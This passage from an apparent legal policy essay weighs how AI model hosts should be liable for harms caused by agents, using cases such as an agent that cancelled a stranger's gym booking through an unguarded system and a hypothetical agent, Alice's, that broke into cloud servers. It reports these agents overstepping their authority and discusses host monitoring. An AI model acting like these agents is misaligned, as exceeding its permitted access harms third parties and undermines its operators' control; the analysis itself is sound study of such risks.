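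Monitoring also threatens privacy, as Lichtman and Posner accept in discussing crank phone calls. A telephone company could deter such calls by studying calling patterns, but they would not hold it liable for them, because the monitoring would invade people's privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls. An attack on a hospital's computers is much more serious than a crank call, so it could justify more monitoring. Requiring a host to run a classifier on text it is already processing also intrudes less than requiring it to store every conversation for employees to read. Laidlaw criticises gatekeeper theory for treating the people under supervision merely as sources of misconduct and neglecting their rights to privacy and free expression.

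Deployers might also take less care if hosts had to pay for deployers' mistakes. Lichtman and Posner compare this to road accidents. Pedestrians can protect themselves by looking before they cross, but that does not free drivers from liability. Courts reduce the damages a careless pedestrian can recover. They could likewise make a careless deployer reimburse the host, although this would not influence a deployer with nothing to lose. The host would have to restrain such a deployer in other ways, for example by refusing requests that give the model a tool for deleting backups.

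A harder objection to answer is that a duty would strengthen large hosts, some of which compete with their own customers. *The New Gatekeepers* describes how governments already make firms inspect and punish other businesses, and warns that a poorly designed system creates "unaccountable authority". OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX over Cursor shows how easily safety and commercial reasons can get mixed up. Hosts' contracts already let them cut off almost anyone, but a duty would give them a respectable excuse for doing so. A legislature that imposed the duty could limit this abuse by also requiring hosts to give reasons and hear appeals.

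### Offenders who move to another model

A duty prevents less harm than it seems to if the customers a host cuts off carry on elsewhere. Suppose a new duty makes a host cut off customers who cause $10 million of harm a year. If the customers responsible for 60% of that harm move to another model and cause just as much there, the duty prevents $4 million of harm a year.

More generally, let *H* be the harm that the duty appears to prevent, *m* the share of that harm caused by people who move, and *r* the fraction of their earlier harm that they still cause after moving. Then

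harm really prevented = *H*(1 − *mr*).

The result depends a great deal on who moves and where they go.

| Assumption | Harm really prevented |
|---|---|
| Nobody moves | $10 million |
| 60% move and cause as much harm as before | $4 million |
| 60% move, but they had caused 80% of the harm | $2 million |
| 60% move, but the next host's safeguards halve the harm they cause | $7 million |
| Every large host has the same duty, so only 20% find another model | $8 million |

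If the duty cost $5 million a year, it would be worthwhile in three of these five cases. The $2 million case is worrying because skilled criminals are probably both the most harmful customers and the best at finding another model. The $8 million case is a good argument for giving all large hosts the same duty, but some offenders would still turn to open-weight models.

Misaligned agents are different because their deployers are not trying to keep the harm going. If the fault is in the model, a deployer solves the problem by switching to a better one. If the fault is in the agent's permissions, it remains after the switch, and a warning to the deployer would do more good than a ban.

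### Five standards for the fitness-class agent

A law could hold hosts to any of five standards, from no duty beyond the contract to strict liability. The table shows how each would apply to the agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation, on the assumption that the law would compensate someone for losing a place on a waitlist. Current law generally would not.

| Standard | Effect in the gym case | Main weakness |
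|---|---|---|
| Contract alone | Anthropic could suspend Bird but would owe the member and the booking company nothing | Victims are not parties to the contract |
| Action on notice | Anthropic would not pay for the first cancellation, but might for later ones if it ignored a report | The first victim gets nothing, and may not know which host to notify |
| Reasonable care, including monitoring | Anthropic would pay if careful training, testing or monitoring would have prevented the cancellation | It is unclear how much care is reasonable |
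| A safe harbour earned by good practice | Anthropic would not pay if it had followed recognised practices | The practices may be out of date or miss the relevant risk |
| Strict liability | Anthropic would pay however careful it had been | Hosts might withdraw useful services |

Under *contract alone*, a host has no reason to protect strangers unless harm to them would also damage its business. *Action on notice* takes little effort and respects privacy. It suits misuse that continues for weeks, but a misaligned agent may do all its damage in one step. It can also discourage a host from looking for misbehavior, because anything the host finds may count as knowledge that obliges it to act.

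A duty of reasonable care covers what a host should have discovered as well as what it knew. Anthropic might argue that no sensible classifier would flag one cancellation among millions. The other side would point out that the agent itself clearly described what it was doing. A court might find the monitoring adequate and still ask whether Anthropic had tested how Claude behaves when a booking system lacks access checks.

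A safe harbour gives hosts more certainty, though Truth on the Market's *Decorative Safe Harbors* argues that the Supreme Court's *Cox* ruling may have made existing safe harbours for internet companies largely irrelevant.

Deciding how much protection to give is also difficult. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) explains why in discussing a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, under which gatekeepers such as banks would report suspicious clients to a regulator and receive immunity in return. If the immunity is narrow, a report may hurt the bank by proving that it had seen warning signs. If the immunity is broad, a bank has less reason to keep checking after it files a report. The same problem would arise if a host reported a suspicious agent and left it running.

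Tuch supports the plan anyway and suggests extending it so that gatekeepers working on the same transaction share information. That would help with agents that switch between models, like the one that attacked Shambaugh.

*Strict liability* would spare the gym member from having to prove what Anthropic did wrong. It would also make Anthropic pay when a criminal misused Claude despite excellent safeguards, unless the law limited strict liability to harm caused by misalignment.

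### The Singapore group's test case

IMDA's working group compared negligence and strict liability using its example of Alice, whose agent breaks into a cloud company's servers to get her into a class. Under negligence, even if the model's developer owed the cloud company a duty of care, the company would have to show that the developer breached it. The group suggested that reasonable measures might include training the model to follow instructions, building safeguards against illegal or harmful acts, and telling the firms that use the model about any remaining risks, such as the model sometimes failing to ask for confirmation.

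The group also discussed foreseeability. Negligence law generally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. A company that runs a trading agent should expect that the agent may lose people money, even if nobody expects it to steal from their accounts. By the same logic, Anthropic could not escape liability merely because it had not imagined this particular cancellation. But some harms may be unforeseeable, and in Alice's case a court might consider hacking too far removed from a personal assistant's daily tasks.

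The group also recognised that the break-in could happen even if everyone took reasonable care. Under negligence law, the cloud company and the people whose documents leaked would then bear their own losses. Under strict liability, they could claim from any of a defined set of companies, such as the model developer and the firm that built the agent, and those companies would split the cost later. The law might also require one company to pay first, based on its wealth or its closeness to the harm.

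Members disagreed about whether strict liability suits agents. Some valued quick compensation and the pressure on companies to build safer products. Others worried that companies would avoid markets where a small error could spread widely, and that users would become careless. They also objected that strict liability would treat companies that invest in safety the same as those that do not. That objection seems overstated, because a safer company would cause fewer accidents and so pay less, even though its care would not reduce its liability for the accidents it did cause.

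The group considered several compromises, such as limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to products sold to consumers, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two "hops" of the agent. A one-hop limit might cover the cloud company but not the people who later suffered identity theft. The group also discussed keeping negligence but presuming some facts in the victim's favour. Most members thought existing common law could handle many cases, although victims would find their claims expensive and hard to prove. The group made no policy recommendation.

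### Scholars on negligence and its alternatives

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, gives the fullest defence of negligence. It concerns companies that develop and release general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan thinks a general duty of reasonable care suits models with so many uses. Negligence law can also take account of benefits to people other than the developer. Strict liability for dangerous activities may make companies hold back useful capabilities, because they would pay for the harm without receiving all of the benefit. Hamdani has much the same worry about internet providers.

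But Ramakrishnan also identifies a "remedial black hole". If a company carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer can't win a negligence claim against the company, because the law usually bars such claims for purely financial loss, and there may be no human fraudster to sue instead. The gym member is in much the same position.

Ramakrishnan argues that courts should recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This duty would clearly cover Alice's agent, which broke into a server. It would help the gym member only if a person who cancelled someone else's booking through an unguarded system would have broken the law.

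A second proposal would let a jury infer that a developer was careless if its model plainly malfunctioned, without any further evidence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its software. The inference is weaker for an agent made of several companies' parts. The cancellation suggests that something was wrong, but not whether the problem was in Claude, OpenClaw or Bird's settings. A court might need the host's logs or a replay of the incident to decide.

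Ramakrishnan argues against alternatives to negligence, including the strict liability discussed in Lior's 2020 article. Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. That would distinguish a cloud company that only passed on Bird's requests from one that had switched off a safeguard.

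Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that American courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful. He still expects negligence law to encourage better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Claimants face difficulty, however, because norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) doubt that the law on human agents should apply directly to software. They use that law to identify problems to avoid, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and look to engineering for solutions. They rely mainly on APIs, which can limit what an agent does on another company's computers, and on training models to behave acceptably, but both failed at the gym.

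Their approach is still useful for dividing responsibility, because the booking company could have fixed the API and Anthropic could have improved the training. IMDA's group similarly noted that a victim's poor security could reduce its claim. That would affect the booking company's claim but not that of the displaced member, who had no control over the API or the training.

### Control, severity and the host's part in the fault

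IMDA's paper suggests that responsibility should generally reflect each party's control, access to information and closeness to users. This supports a heavier duty for an API host, which can stop the next request, than for a directory whose users have already downloaded an agent. However, hosts may give up control to avoid responsibility. Lichtman and Posner describe taxi companies that turn each cab into a separate company, and want courts to be sceptical of any inability that a business has chosen for itself. A host that signs a zero data retention contract with a hospital has a much better justification than those taxi companies. A court should therefore ask what control a host could reasonably have kept, as well as what it had.

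The severity of a possible harm is a good reason to require more monitoring, because preventing a serious attack can justify more false alarms and intrusion. But a duty based on the harm to each victim would not cover faults that do a little damage to many people. If an update led agents to cancel 50,000 bookings worth $20 each, the total loss would be $1 million, though no single victim would find it worthwhile to sue.

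A host's own part in the fault is the strongest reason for a stricter duty. Over-removal, displacement and power over competitors are problems with removing customers, but a host can retrain its model without removing anyone. If Claude tends to exploit missing access checks, for example, Anthropic can look for that fault with simulated tasks instead of customers' messages, then retrain Claude.

Control and fault do not always lie with the same company. A cloud company that serves another developer's model has control but little of the fault, so it can reasonably be expected to stop a dangerous agent but not to redesign the model. The maker of an open-weight model may be responsible for a flaw but unable to correct the copies already in use, so most of its duty would have to apply before release.

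Holding a host liable for its own faults gives it a reason not to look for them. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage AI companies from investigating and disclosing risks that outsiders do not yet understand. Anthropic published damaging findings about Mythos 5, but its lawyers might have advised against that if every admission helped a claimant. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate and reduce these risks before anyone is hurt.
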